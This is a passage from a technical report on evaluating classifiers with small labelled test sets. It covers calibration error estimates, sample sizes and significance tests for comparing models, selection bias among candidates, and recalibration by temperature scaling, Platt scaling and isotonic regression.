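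Adding a small random amount to every score can also make the assumption true, because it smooths out any sharp jumps in the relation between score and frequency. In three tests, two of them with fine-tuned BERT classifiers, noise on a scale of about 0.016 had almost no effect on AUC.

Ciosek and colleagues needed about ten million items to bring the guaranteed upper limit to within about 0.02 of the true ECE. According to their theory, this gap shrinks in proportion to the cube root of the number of items. If that rate held down to 200 items, the limit would be about 0.7 above the true ECE, which makes it useless.

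Ordinary ECE was very competitive with the guaranteed methods in three of the four artificial examples. In the fourth it failed completely, and more data didn't help, as one would expect if binning masked the miscalibration. A developer with a few hundred items can't get a useful guarantee and has to assume that the relation between score and frequency is fairly simple.

### A test with known probabilities

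On real data, nobody knows the true probability of each label, so it is hard to check how well a calibration measure works. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) gets around this by using short texts generated from simulated worlds with known rules. One text describes a company's finances, and the question is whether the company will default within a year. The text leaves out some of the information that decides the outcome, and the rules give the exact probability of default based on what remains.

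The researchers treated these exact probabilities as a classifier's scores and estimated their calibration error from randomly drawn labels. The true error is 0, but the estimate was positive at every sample size, both for company defaults and for a similar task about peer review. The estimate approached 0 as the samples grew.

Their measure differs from ordinary ECE. It divides the items in each of about fifty overlapping groups into ten score bins, weights the gap in each bin by the bin's share of all items, and reports the largest weighted gap. Picking the largest of several hundred gaps adds upward bias, so the result confirms that a small test set makes calibration look worse, but not by how much it inflates ECE. Large differences were visible despite the noise. For example, a constant score equal to the prevalence, which is calibrated overall but not within each group, had a much higher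 estimated error than a simple trained classifier.

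## How many test examples does it take to tell which model is better?

Telling which of two models is better usually takes between a couple of hundred test items and several thousand. The number depends on the true gap between the models and on how much that gap varies from item to item. Halving the gap quadruples the number. Comparing models by log-loss may take five times as many items as comparing them by F1 when one model is badly overconfident, and about the same number once that model is calibrated.

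### The difference on each item

When two models have scored the same *n* test items, a developer can subtract one model's loss from the other's on each item. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of *s*, their average has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. The average difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.

The alternative is to work out a standard error for each model separately and combine the two. This overstates the noise because some items are hard for both models, and a test set with many such items raises both losses. Subtraction removes the shared part:

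s² = s_A² + s_B² − 2r × s_A × s_B

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two models' losses, and *r* is the correlation between them. If the standard deviations are equal and *r* is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, so half as many items give the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in noise, since even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same items. When items come in groups, such as several messages from one user, he applies a clustered standard error to the paired differences.

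The sample-size rule follows from the standard error. Suppose the true gap is *d*. The measured gap varies around *d*, and it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen in 80% of test sets, *d* must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. So d = 2.80 × s/√n, and

n = 7.85 × s²/d²

The 80% is the power of the test, meaning the chance that it detects a gap of size *d*. The table gives the number of items for three values of each quantity:

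| Standard deviation of paired differences | d = 0.10 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31 | 126 | 785 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 785 | 4,900 |
| 2.0 | 3,140 | 12,560 | 78,500 |

A developer can estimate *s* from validation data before paying for test labels. The estimate will be too low if the validation data contain none of a model's rare confident errors.

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 969 items, and he concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. He assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12 for the paired differences, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. The correct number under his assumptions is 727. His advice still holds as a rough guide, because a correlation of 1/3 would give 969.

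A model's answers can change from run to run, for example when a guard model reasons before giving its verdict. Averaging several runs per item removes some of this noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, sampling ten answers per item instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

The rule relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly on very small test sets. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons of right and wrong answers on 3 to 100 items. With few items, intervals based on the normal approximation or the bootstrap contained the true gap too rarely, while a Bayesian method that models the correlation did well. The 31 in the table is therefore too low.

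### Choosing is easier than proving

A developer who has to pick one of two models doesn't need a significant result, only the right order. The chance that a test set puts the models in the wrong order is roughly

Φ(−d√n / s)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With s = 0.5 and d = 0.02, it is 29% on 200 items, 10% on 1,000 and 0.3% on 4,900. So 200 items are only moderately better than a coin toss, but 1,000 are enough for a fairly safe choice even though they would usually not give a significant difference.

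A wrong choice also does little harm when the gap is small. In this example, picking at random raises log-loss by 0.01 on average compared with always picking the better model, and picking with 200 test items raises it by about 0.006. Labeling thousands of items to avoid that makes little sense unless the system will make so many decisions that a gap of 0.02 matters.

### Comparing labels and F1

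Yes-or-no labels allow a simpler test, McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. It ignores the rest because items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect which model makes fewer mistakes. If the models are equally accurate, each item the test uses is like a fair coin toss.

Suppose that on 200 test items, only model A is wrong on 16 and only model B is wrong on 36. If the models were equally accurate, each of these 52 items would be equally likely to go against either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The difference is therefore significant, regardless of how many of the other 148 items both models got wrong.

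A developer with plenty of unlabelled data can save labelling effort by running both models first and labelling only the items on which they disagree. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 5% of items and one of them is right on 60% of those. Their accuracies differ by one point, and the sample-size rule gives a test set of about 3,900 items, of which only about 200 are disagreements that need labels.

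McNemar's test compares numbers of mistakes, and two models that make equally many mistakes can have quite different F1 scores. Averaging per-item differences doesn't work either, because F1 is not defined for a single item. The paired bootstrap compares F1 directly. It resamples items as the ordinary bootstrap does, but keeps both models' labels for each item drawn and computes the difference between their F1 scores on each resample. Like the ordinary bootstrap, it is unreliable with few positives.

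A permutation test is a common alternative. It swaps the two models' labels for each item with probability one half, recomputes the difference in F1, and repeats this many times. If the models are equally good, swapping should make no systematic difference, so the p-value is the share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, computed how often such tests detect a difference in F1. One classifier had a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, the other 0.6 and 0.9, so their F1 scores were 0.615 and 0.720:

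| Items | Positives | Power, Hsu and colleagues' test | Power, permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 87% | 85% |
| 100 | 40 | 47% | 45% |
| 50 | 20 | 26% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19% | 19% |

Here too, the number of positives matters more than the number of items. If only 20 of 1,000 test items were positive, a gap of more than ten points in F1 would go undetected four times out of five. But a large enough gap can be detected with very few positives. Hsu and colleagues calculate that 1,584 pregnancies with just four cases would give 98% power to distinguish two prenatal tests for Down's syndrome with F1 scores of 0.894 and 0.065, even at a much stricter significance level of 0.1%.

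Their method assumes that the two classifiers' predictions are independent. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail when one model is an improved version of the other, and that the test then loses power. A developer choosing between fine-tuned networks is usually in this situation.

### Models A and B on 200 items

Models A and B from the 20-item example can show how the choice of measure affects the noise. Suppose that both keep their error rates on new test sets of 200 items, half of them positive, and that their errors are unrelated. Each measure has its own true order, which is the order on unlimited data. By log-loss B is better, while by F1 and the Brier score A is better. In the table, a wrong order is one that contradicts the true order for the same measure:

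| Measure | True value, A | True value, B | Wrong order on 200 items | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.692 | 0.500 | 10% | 990 |
| Brier score | 0.100 | 0.160 | about 1% | 320 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | about 0.25% | 200 |
| Log-loss, A recalibrated | 0.325 | 0.500 | about 0.25% | 190 |

Model A's confident errors cause the noise in the first row. Each one adds 6.9 to A's total loss, so the standard deviation of the paired differences is 2.14. If a test set happens to contain 14 of these errors instead of the expected 20, A will usually appear to have the lower log-loss. Changing A's scores to 0.9 and 0.1 cuts the standard deviation to 0.86. This makes log-loss as dependable as F1, even though the true gap, which now favours A, is slightly smaller than before.

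Whether log-loss is noisier than F1 therefore depends on how well calibrated the candidates are. Calibration matters even more when the models' errors are correlated. Suppose B is also wrong on every item that A gets wrong. Then B can't have a higher F1 than A on any test set, and after recalibration it almost never has a lower log-loss. But log-loss before recalibration still ranks the two in the wrong order about 6% of the time, because comparing them on the same items removes little of the noise when a shared error gives A a loss of 6.9 and B a loss of only 1.6.

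Log-loss can't do better than F1 in this example, because each model has only two scores, which carry no more information than the predicted labels. Real classifiers give graded scores, so log-loss can also use how far off each wrong prediction is.

### An experiment with 22,000 models

Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2007) tested which measure picks the best model when data are scarce in *Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty*. They trained about 2,000 models on each of 11 binary tasks, using 4,000 training items per model. The models were of ten types, including small neural networks, support vector machines, logistic regression and several kinds of decision tree. They used another 1,000 items to recalibrate every model by Platt scaling, which multiplies a classifier's raw output by one fitted number, adds a second and applies the sigmoid.

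They then simulated a developer who has only 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 items for selecting a model. They picked the model that did best on those items by one measure, the selection metric, and scored it on a large independent test set by another, the reporting metric. They then calculated how far it fell short of the best model in the library on the reporting metric. They put all measures on a common scale, where 0 is the result of always predicting the most common class and 1 is the best result any of their models reached. They repeated everything five times with different splits of the data and covered eight measures and one combination of three of them.

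With 100 or 200 test items, choosing a model by log-loss gave the best results on every reporting metric. Even a developer who cared only about F-score (another name for F1), accuracy or AUC did better choosing by log-loss than by that metric. With 500 items, choosing by AUC worked about as well on average as choosing by log-loss. With 1,000, most measures worked about equally well, but F-score, accuracy and two others were still worse.

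Selecting models by F-score was among the worst ways to find one that did well on other metrics, but with larger selection sets it became the best way to find one with a high F-score. Skalak and colleagues attribute this to a large mismatch between F-score and the other metrics. Even with unlimited data, the model with the best log-loss is not the one with the best F-score. The noise in F-score outweighs this mismatch on a small selection set, but not on a larger one.

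They offer two explanations for the success of log-loss, without evidence for either. It is the measure that maximum-likelihood estimation uses for yes-or-no outcomes, and it penalises large errors most heavily, which may help when there is little data. It seems at least as likely that log-loss succeeds because it separates models that F-score leaves tied or nearly tied. On 100 items with a handful of positives, F-score can take only a limited number of values, so among 2,000 models many will tie or differ by a single item.

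The result depends on calibration. When Skalak and colleagues repeated the experiment with unrecalibrated scores, choosing by log-loss missed some of the models that were best at ranking items, because their poor probabilities gave them a high log-loss. Choosing by accuracy or AUC quite often picked a model whose log-loss was worse than that of a constant score equal to the prevalence.

These results may not apply to fine-tuned language models. All the models tested were small and predate the transformer, the network design behind BERT and its successors. A developer with 200 labelled items also doesn't have another 1,000 for recalibration, although the results were similar for models that were well calibrated without it. The library of 2,000 models of ten types included many poor ones, whereas a developer today more often chooses between a few similar candidates.

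### Newer tests of the same question

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, asked a closely related question about neural networks. A network changes throughout training, and the developer keeps the version that does best on validation data. The researchers compared choosing that version by a validation loss with choosing it by the target measure, which was accuracy, macro-F1 or a correlation coefficient. They tested small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a 50-layer network on two image datasets.

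When the model was chosen only after training had finished, choosing by the target measure was often as good as choosing by a loss, or better. This contradicts the 2007 result. Larger validation sets explain only part of the difference, since the smallest here had about 135 items. The lack of recalibration probably explains more. As in Guo and colleagues' training curves, the loss on held-out data can rise while the predicted labels are still improving, and log-loss then selects a version of the model from too early in training.

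When the validation measure also decided when to stop training, however, choosing by accuracy or macro-F1 could give worse results than choosing by a loss. Training ended after 20 passes without an improvement. Accuracy and macro-F1 probably did worse because they move in steps on a small validation set and often stay level for a while, which the rule counts as no improvement. Apicella and colleagues conclude that no criterion is best in every setting.

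*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) compares measures for selecting language models to judge other models' behaviour. It reports that choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on positives and the recall on negatives, identified the best judge more often than choosing by F1, typically by two to five percentage points, regardless of the sample size used to evaluate the judged models. The best judge was the one that best ranked other models, so the result may not carry over to a classifier that has to block individual requests.

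### How many labels a comparison of ECE needs

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many labels it takes to show that one model is better calibrated than another. Its method corrects an instruction-tuned language model's confidence without labels, using its base model as a calibrated reference. A developer therefore first needs to know that the base model is the better calibrated of the two.

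For three pairs of models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, they drew 1,000 random subsets of each size from 10 to 1,000 questions and computed both models' ECE on each. They looked for the smallest size at which the base model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of subsets:

| Model | ECE on MMLU-Redux, base → tuned | Labels, MMLU-Redux | Labels, MMLU | Labels, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
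| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% → 12.7% | 159 | 110 | 197 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% → 25.3% | 49 | 48 | 78 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.3% → 16.6% | 126 | 75 | 750 |

Fewer than 200 labels were enough in eight of the nine cases. But the gaps on MMLU-Redux were between 10 and 23 points, far larger than those between most candidates. If the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, detecting a two-point gap would take about 4,000 labels for Qwen or Ministral. The guard models that Lek and colleagues compared were often within two points of each other, so a few hundred labels would rarely be enough to tell which was better.

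The criterion is also more lenient than the sample-size rule. With a single test set of the size given in the table, a developer would almost always rank the models correctly but would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Reaching 80% power takes about twice as many labeled examples.

### One trained model or a training method

All these calculations compare two finished models. If you want to know which training method is better, the random seed adds noise that no test set can remove. The seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models, as in the Laya study.

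Suppose one method's log-loss is 0.02 lower than another's on average, and each method's log-loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds. With one run of each, the worse method produces the better model 24% of the time, so someone comparing the two models would choose the wrong method that often even with an unlimited test set. This matters to anyone who plans to retrain or who publishes the method, but not to a developer who will deploy one of the two trained models.

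*Calibration-then-Calculation* (Fan, Si and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect for networks that predict clicks on advertisements. They trained each version 60 times and tested it on up to two million items, so the test set added little noise. Removing six useful inputs made the network worse, but comparing one run with them to one run without them identified the better version only 81.8% of the time. The figure ranged from 61.5% to 84.8% for pairs of different network designs.

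Much of this noise came from shifts in the overall level of the scores from run to run. When Fan and colleagues removed the shift by adding one fitted constant to all logits, the 81.8% rose to 88.8%, and every other comparison of networks improved too. But they note that this correction hides the advantage of a method that reliably gets the level right.

In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, with 50 runs of each combination. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points. By the usual formula, five runs of each method would detect a gap of about 0.2 points where accuracy varied least and 1.2 points where it varied most. Huang tried to reduce the noise by adjusting for each run's validation loss early in training. This narrowed the intervals by at most 9% with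 50 runs, and widened them in all nine comparisons with 10 runs.

Cross-validation trains and tests on several splits of the same data. This provides repeated runs and more test items, but the results are not independent because the training sets overlap. For this reason, *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, warns against applying a paired t-test to them and recommends five repetitions of a two-way split instead.

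### The winner's score is too high

With more than two candidates, the winner is probably both good and lucky. Suppose that several models all have a true F1 of 0.80 on a balanced test set of 200 items, where the standard error is 0.031, and that the correlation between their errors of measurement is 0.5. The expected F1 of the highest scorer is then:

| Models compared | Expected F1 of the winner | Excess over the true value |
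|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.825 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.841 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.855 | 0.055 |

Choosing the winner does no harm here, since all the models are equally good, but it would be a mistake to report 0.841 as its performance or to conclude that it beats an older model with a well-measured F1 of 0.82. Choosing by log-loss also leads to a winner's curse. The effect is worst for overconfident models, because the winner will tend to be one whose confident errors happened not to appear in the test set.

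*Optimal feature selection for firewall log analysis using Machine learning* (2026) describes this mistake in its own first experiment. The researchers searched for the set of input features with the highest cross-validated accuracy, then reported that same accuracy as the result. They call the estimate optimistically biased and add a second experiment, in which they choose features on validation data and use the test data once, after the search. A developer with 400 labelled items can do the same by choosing a model on 200 and measuring it on the other 200.

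Comparing more models also produces more differences that look significant by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides 5% by 45, which roughly doubles the number of test examples needed for 80% power. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of language models with a correction of this kind. It found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

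## Should the models be recalibrated before one is chosen?

If a developer can recalibrate the chosen model, it makes sense to recalibrate every candidate before comparing log-loss. Otherwise the developer may reject the model that separates the classes best because of miscalibration that fitting one or two parameters would correct. A developer who needs only labels can skip recalibration and compare F1 at tuned cut-offs, because recalibration that keeps the items in the same order can't change the best F1 a model can reach.

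### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling divides every logit *z* by one fitted number, the temperature *T*:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log-loss on labelled items that the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling goes wrong if the classifier makes no mistakes on the labelled items used to fit the temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that the best temperature is then 0, which turns every score into 0 or 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy has about an 8% chance of making no mistakes on 50 items. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1. Berta and colleagues instead mix each rescaled score with the constant 0.5, which gets a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of labelled items.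 With 50 items, no score can then exceed about 0.99.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

The second number shifts all the logits by the same amount, which temperature scaling can't do. Platt's original method also softens the labels during fitting, so that *a* can't grow without limit when the two classes are perfectly separated. *Probability Calibration Trees* gives the softened labels as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positives and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negatives, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of each. With 25 of each, the labels become 0.963 and 0.037.

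Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The algorithm sorts the labelled items by score and starts with each item as its own block. It then merges any block with the next one up if the lower block has a higher share of positives, and repeats this until no such pair is left. If six items, from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the second, third and fourth items merge, and the new scores are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. The number of fitted values can grow with the amount of data. A new negative item that lands in the top block, where the score is 1, has an infinite log-loss, so isotonic scores need clipping or smoothing.

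### With 50, 200 or 1,000 labels

If the fitted curve has the right shape, estimating *p* numbers from *n* labels raises log-loss on new items by about p/(2n) on average. Temperature scaling estimates one number, so the increase is about 0.010 with 50 labels, 0.0025 with 200 and 0.0005 with 1,000. Platt scaling estimates two, so its increase is twice as large. These increases are much smaller than model A's calibration error of 0.367, but with 50 labels either method may make a well-calibrated classifier slightly worse.

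Platt scaling also needs enough positives to fit *b*. With 5 positives among 50 labels, the standard error of *b* is at least 0.47, so chance can easily make the odds 1.6 times too high or too low. With 100 positives among 1,000 labels, that factor is about 1.1.

Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling. According to the scikit-learn documentation, it can overfit small sets but should match or outperform Platt scaling with more than roughly 1,000 labels. The figure comes from *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), an early study of how much data the two methods need.

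Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found that recalibrating the released version of Laya took fewer labels. They divided 1,065 synthetic items into four groups by type of question and number of possible answers, and recalibrated each group separately. Temperature scaling needed 10 labels per group to cut the groups' average ECE by about a third, while Platt scaling needed 20 and isotonic regression needed 80. Platt scaling began to give a lower ECE than temperature scaling at 40 labels per group. With up to 320 labels per group, the ECE was 0.046 for Platt scaling and 0.078 for temperature scaling.

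With 50 to 300 labels, the choice of calibration method may matter little. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared isotonic regression with a two-parameter sigmoid for correcting ratings. Their average errors differed by at most 0.005 at every size, and neither method was consistently ahead. But with 200 labels, isotonic regression's error varied more than twice as much as the sigmoid's between random samples. The study corrected ratings, not probabilities, so its results don't cover the infinite log-loss that isotonic regression can cause.

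### What happens to the labels

At a cut-off of 0.5, temperature scaling doesn't change any labels, so F1 stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property.

Platt scaling can change a model's predicted labels. In the 1,000-item example, Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −ln 3 undoes the effect of training with triple weight on positives, which lowers log-loss from 0.311 to 0.258. But the predicted probability for the 200 items in the middle group falls from 0.563 back to 0.3, so they are no longer labelled positive at a cut-off of 0.5, and F1 drops from 0.553 to 0.513.

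To keep the old labels, the developer applies the same formula to the old cut-off as to the scores. A cut-off of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so its new value is 1/(1 + e^(−b)) = 0.25. At that cut-off, F1 is 0.553 again.

Temperature scaling barely helps this classifier. The best temperature, about 0.92, lowers log-loss only from 0.311 to 0.310. The scores need a shift, but temperature scaling only rescales the logits, so it can't move a score of 0.563 below 0.5.

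### Models A and B after recalibration

For model A, a temperature of 3.14 produces the calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.1. This lowers its log-loss from 0.692 to 0.325, while model B's stays at 0.500. Model A then has the better log-loss as well as the better F1 score.

Even 50 labels are enough to show that model A has a lower log-loss than model B after recalibration. Model A makes five mistakes on 50 items on average. If it makes only one, the fitted temperature gives scores of 0.98 and 0.02, and the log-loss on new items is 0.409. If it makes ten, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the log-loss is 0.362. Both are well below model B's 0.500. The fitted temperature is noisy, but even a rough correction removes most of the extra log-loss caused by poor calibration.

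Recalibration doesn't always make the two measures agree. Suppose that a second classifier for the 1,000 items is also perfectly calibrated but sorts them into only two groups:

| Classifier | Scores (items) | Best F1 | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 0.6 (100), 0.3 (200), 0.02 (700) | 0.553 | 0.258 |
| Two groups | 0.53 (170), 0.053 (830) | 0.592 | 0.290 |

Recalibration would not help, because neither classifier has any calibration error to remove. The first identifies 700 items that are almost certainly negative, which lowers its log-loss and makes it the better choice for someone who wants to discard safe items without checking them. Someone who needs a single list of suspected positives is better served by the second, which has a higher F1 because it is better at collecting likely positives into one group.

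Log-loss can also remain misleading if the recalibration method doesn't suit the scores. In Khan and Misri's data, Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 possible answers and underconfident on questions with three to five. Each row below except the first shows results on items that the researchers did not use for fitting:

| Recalibration of Laya | ECE, all items | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
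| None | 0.073 | 0.694 | 0.184 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.173 | 0.660 | 0.219 |
| One temperature per group | 0.039 | 0.508 | 0.169 |
| Platt scaling per group | 0.036 | 0.534 | 0.170 |
| Isotonic regression per group | 0.051 | 0.570 | 0.173 |

The log-loss and Brier score here are based on whether Laya's top answer was right. Recalibrating with a single temperature lowered log-loss slightly but more than doubled ECE. It reduced Laya's confidence in its confident mistakes on the 12-answer questions, which dominate log-loss, but made its answers to the other questions even more underconfident. Someone comparing Laya with another model after this correction would have underestimated Laya.

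*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes another failure, for models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Class weights had given the tree-based models scores with two peaks, which temperature scaling did not correct. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models.

### Choosing an epoch by recalibrated loss

The same question comes up within a single training run, where the candidates are versions of one network after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data). Berta and colleagues argue that developers should choose the epoch with the best refinement and correct the calibration afterwards. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation data and record the remaining log-loss, then keep the epoch where it is lowest.

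They tested this on two image networks and three datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. A tenth of the training images served as validation data. The table shows average log-loss on the test data, after temperature scaling in every case, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch:

| Network and dataset | Chosen by log-loss | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by log-loss after temperature scaling |
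|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Compared with choosing by ordinary log-loss, the method lowered test log-loss by 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR datasets and made almost no difference on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-10 it also raised accuracy by about half a percentage point, probably because the epoch chosen by ordinary log-loss came before the network had finished learning to separate the classes.

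Berta and colleagues then trained boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets, each with between 1,000 and 100,000 items. They used the recalibrated loss to choose the training settings as well as the stopping point. This loss helped in most cases on the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 items. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage became clear only at about 10,000 items, which corresponds to 1,600 validation items.

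A developer with 200 validation items therefore can't count on this gain. Neighbouring epochs usually differ much less than models A and B, and a few hundred labels are too few to reliably rank candidates that are 3% apart. Berta and colleagues suggest the Brier score as a simpler alternative because it is less sensitive to changes in overconfidence. It did about as well as their method on the image datasets other than CIFAR-100.

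### Which method works best on tabular models?

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) recalibrated 21 kinds of classifier on binary tabular tasks. Their methods included two that extend the ones above. Beta calibration fits separate coefficients for ln *s* and ln(1 − *s*), plus a constant, so it can correct high and low scores by different amounts. Venn–Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new item, once with the item labelled positive and once with it labelled negative, and combines the two results.

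| Method | Average change in log-loss | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Platt scaling lowered log-loss on average but helped in only half the cases, so the average improvement must come from large gains for badly calibrated models. Isotonic regression slightly raised log-loss but lowered the Brier score by 3.7%, as one would expect if it sometimes gave a wrong score of exactly 0 or 1. Several of the strongest models, including the boosted-tree method CatBoost, seldom benefited from any recalibration. Part of the harm may come from training the models on less data, because the researchers set aside some of the labelled training examples for recalibration.

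Platt scaling did much better in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). Averaged over three sets of binary tasks, it was among the three best methods when applied to logits. Some software applies it directly to scores between 0 and 1, and that version made older tabular models worse. It can't leave well-calibrated scores unchanged, whatever parameter values it fits.

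The benchmark ranks methods by how much they lower the Brier score on test data. Methods that sort scores into bins looked good by ECE but often made the Brier score worse because they erased differences between items. Recalibration helped image networks far more consistently than it helped older tabular models. Neither study included fine-tuned language models, which probably become overconfident in a way closer to the image networks.

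### Finding the labels

Fitting a temperature on the test items makes the measured log-loss too low by about p/n on average, where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of items. For one temperature and 200 items, that is 0.005. If every candidate model gets one temperature, the biases are similar and largely cancel when the models are compared. Berta and colleagues found that fitting and measuring on the same validation items chose training epochs about as well as using separate items for each.

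The bias is much larger for flexible methods. Khan and Misri's isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.000 on the items they fitted it on and 0.108 on held-out ones. For Platt scaling the two figures were 0.035 and 0.078, and for temperature scaling they were almost equal.

Splitting a small set removes the bias but leaves less data for fitting the temperatures and for comparing the models. If a developer fits temperatures on 100 of 200 items and compares models A and B on the other 100, the standard error of the difference rises by 41%. The chance of ranking the models wrongly after recalibration rises from about 0.25% to about 2%. That is still low because the gap between A and B is large, but the loss of precision matters more when two models are similar.

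Cross-fitting is a compromise that works like the ten-part method for choosing a cut-off when labels are scarce. The developer splits the 200 items into five parts, fits each model's temperature on four of them and applies it to the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out once lets all 200 items count towards the comparison. The developer then fits the final temperature on all the items. Both models should use the same five parts, and related items should stay in the same part.

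The result comes from five slightly different corrections, none of them exactly the one the developer will deploy. It also depends on how the items are divided. In Khan and Misri's data, isotonic regression's ECE was 0.108 with one random division but averaged 0.074 over ten. Averaging over several divisions takes very little computation, because the network doesn't need retraining.

Cross-fitting can't show whether the correction will work on different data. When Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven evaluation sets and tested them on the seventh, the average ECE of the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they divided the data randomly. Temperatures fitted on another dataset did little to improve the calibration of guard models, so the labels should come from the kind of data the classifier will be used on.

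If the developer already has validation data, the simplest plan is to fit the temperature on that data rather than on the test set. Guo and colleagues note that the data used to choose training settings can also be used for recalibration.

### Matching the measure to the use

F1 suits a classifier that will output fixed labels, when positives are rare and nobody can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It measures the labels people will act on. It counts a confident mistake the same as any other, which is right if the system treats them alike, and one mislabelled test item can't dominate the result. F1 also works when a system's scores are unavailable, and for searches where nobody can count the true negatives. A developer with a hundred or more positives and a cut-off tuned on separate data has little reason to replace F1 with log-loss. If someone can put a number on the harm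 from each kind of error, total harm is an even better measure.

Log-loss or the Brier score after recalibration is the better guide when the relative importance of different errors may change or different users will set different cut-offs. The developer can then move the cut-off without training or testing a new model. The Brier score is safer on a small test set if a few extreme mistakes dominate log-loss and the cut-offs will stay away from 0 and 1.

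For a system that refers doubtful cases to people, the most direct measure is the share of items it can handle alone at an acceptable error rate. Khan and Misri aimed for 10% errors among the answers that Laya gave without referral:

| Laya's confidence and cut-off | Answered without referral | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence, one cut-off | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Recalibrated by group, one cut-off | 46.3% | 10.5% |
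| Original confidence, one cut-off per group | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Using a separate cut-off for each group worked almost as well as recalibration. Referral depends mainly on ranking items by risk, and the original confidences ranked them well within each group but not across groups. Recalibration made the confidences comparable across groups, so one cut-off could work for all the questions.

Scores used to estimate how common something is must be right on average, and F1 can be a poor guide for this purpose. In the 1,000-item example, 134 items are positive. The cut-off with the best F1 labels 300 items positive, while a cut-off of 0.5 labels 100. The calibrated scores add up to exactly 134, but the scores from weighted training add up to 235.

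*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes how to make such an estimate from many unlabelled items and a few labelled ones. The method fits a correction on the labelled items, then averages the corrected scores over all items. When labels are few, the paper recommends a linear correction with a slope and a constant, because this can be more stable than isotonic regression. Platt scaling without softened labels also makes the average score on the fitting data match the share of positives there, which temperature scaling doesn't guarantee.

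### What to report from a small test set

A reader should be able to tell how much evidence supports a ranking and whether another choice of measure would change it. A useful report contains:

- the number of items and positives, where they came from, and how many users, templates or other groups they represent
- how many models the developer tried, and which data served to choose the model, the cut-off and the recalibration
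- the four counts in the confusion matrix at a stated cut-off, with F1 and its interval
- log-loss before and after recalibration, the log-loss of always predicting the prevalence, and any limit used to clip scores
- the paired difference between the leading models, with its interval
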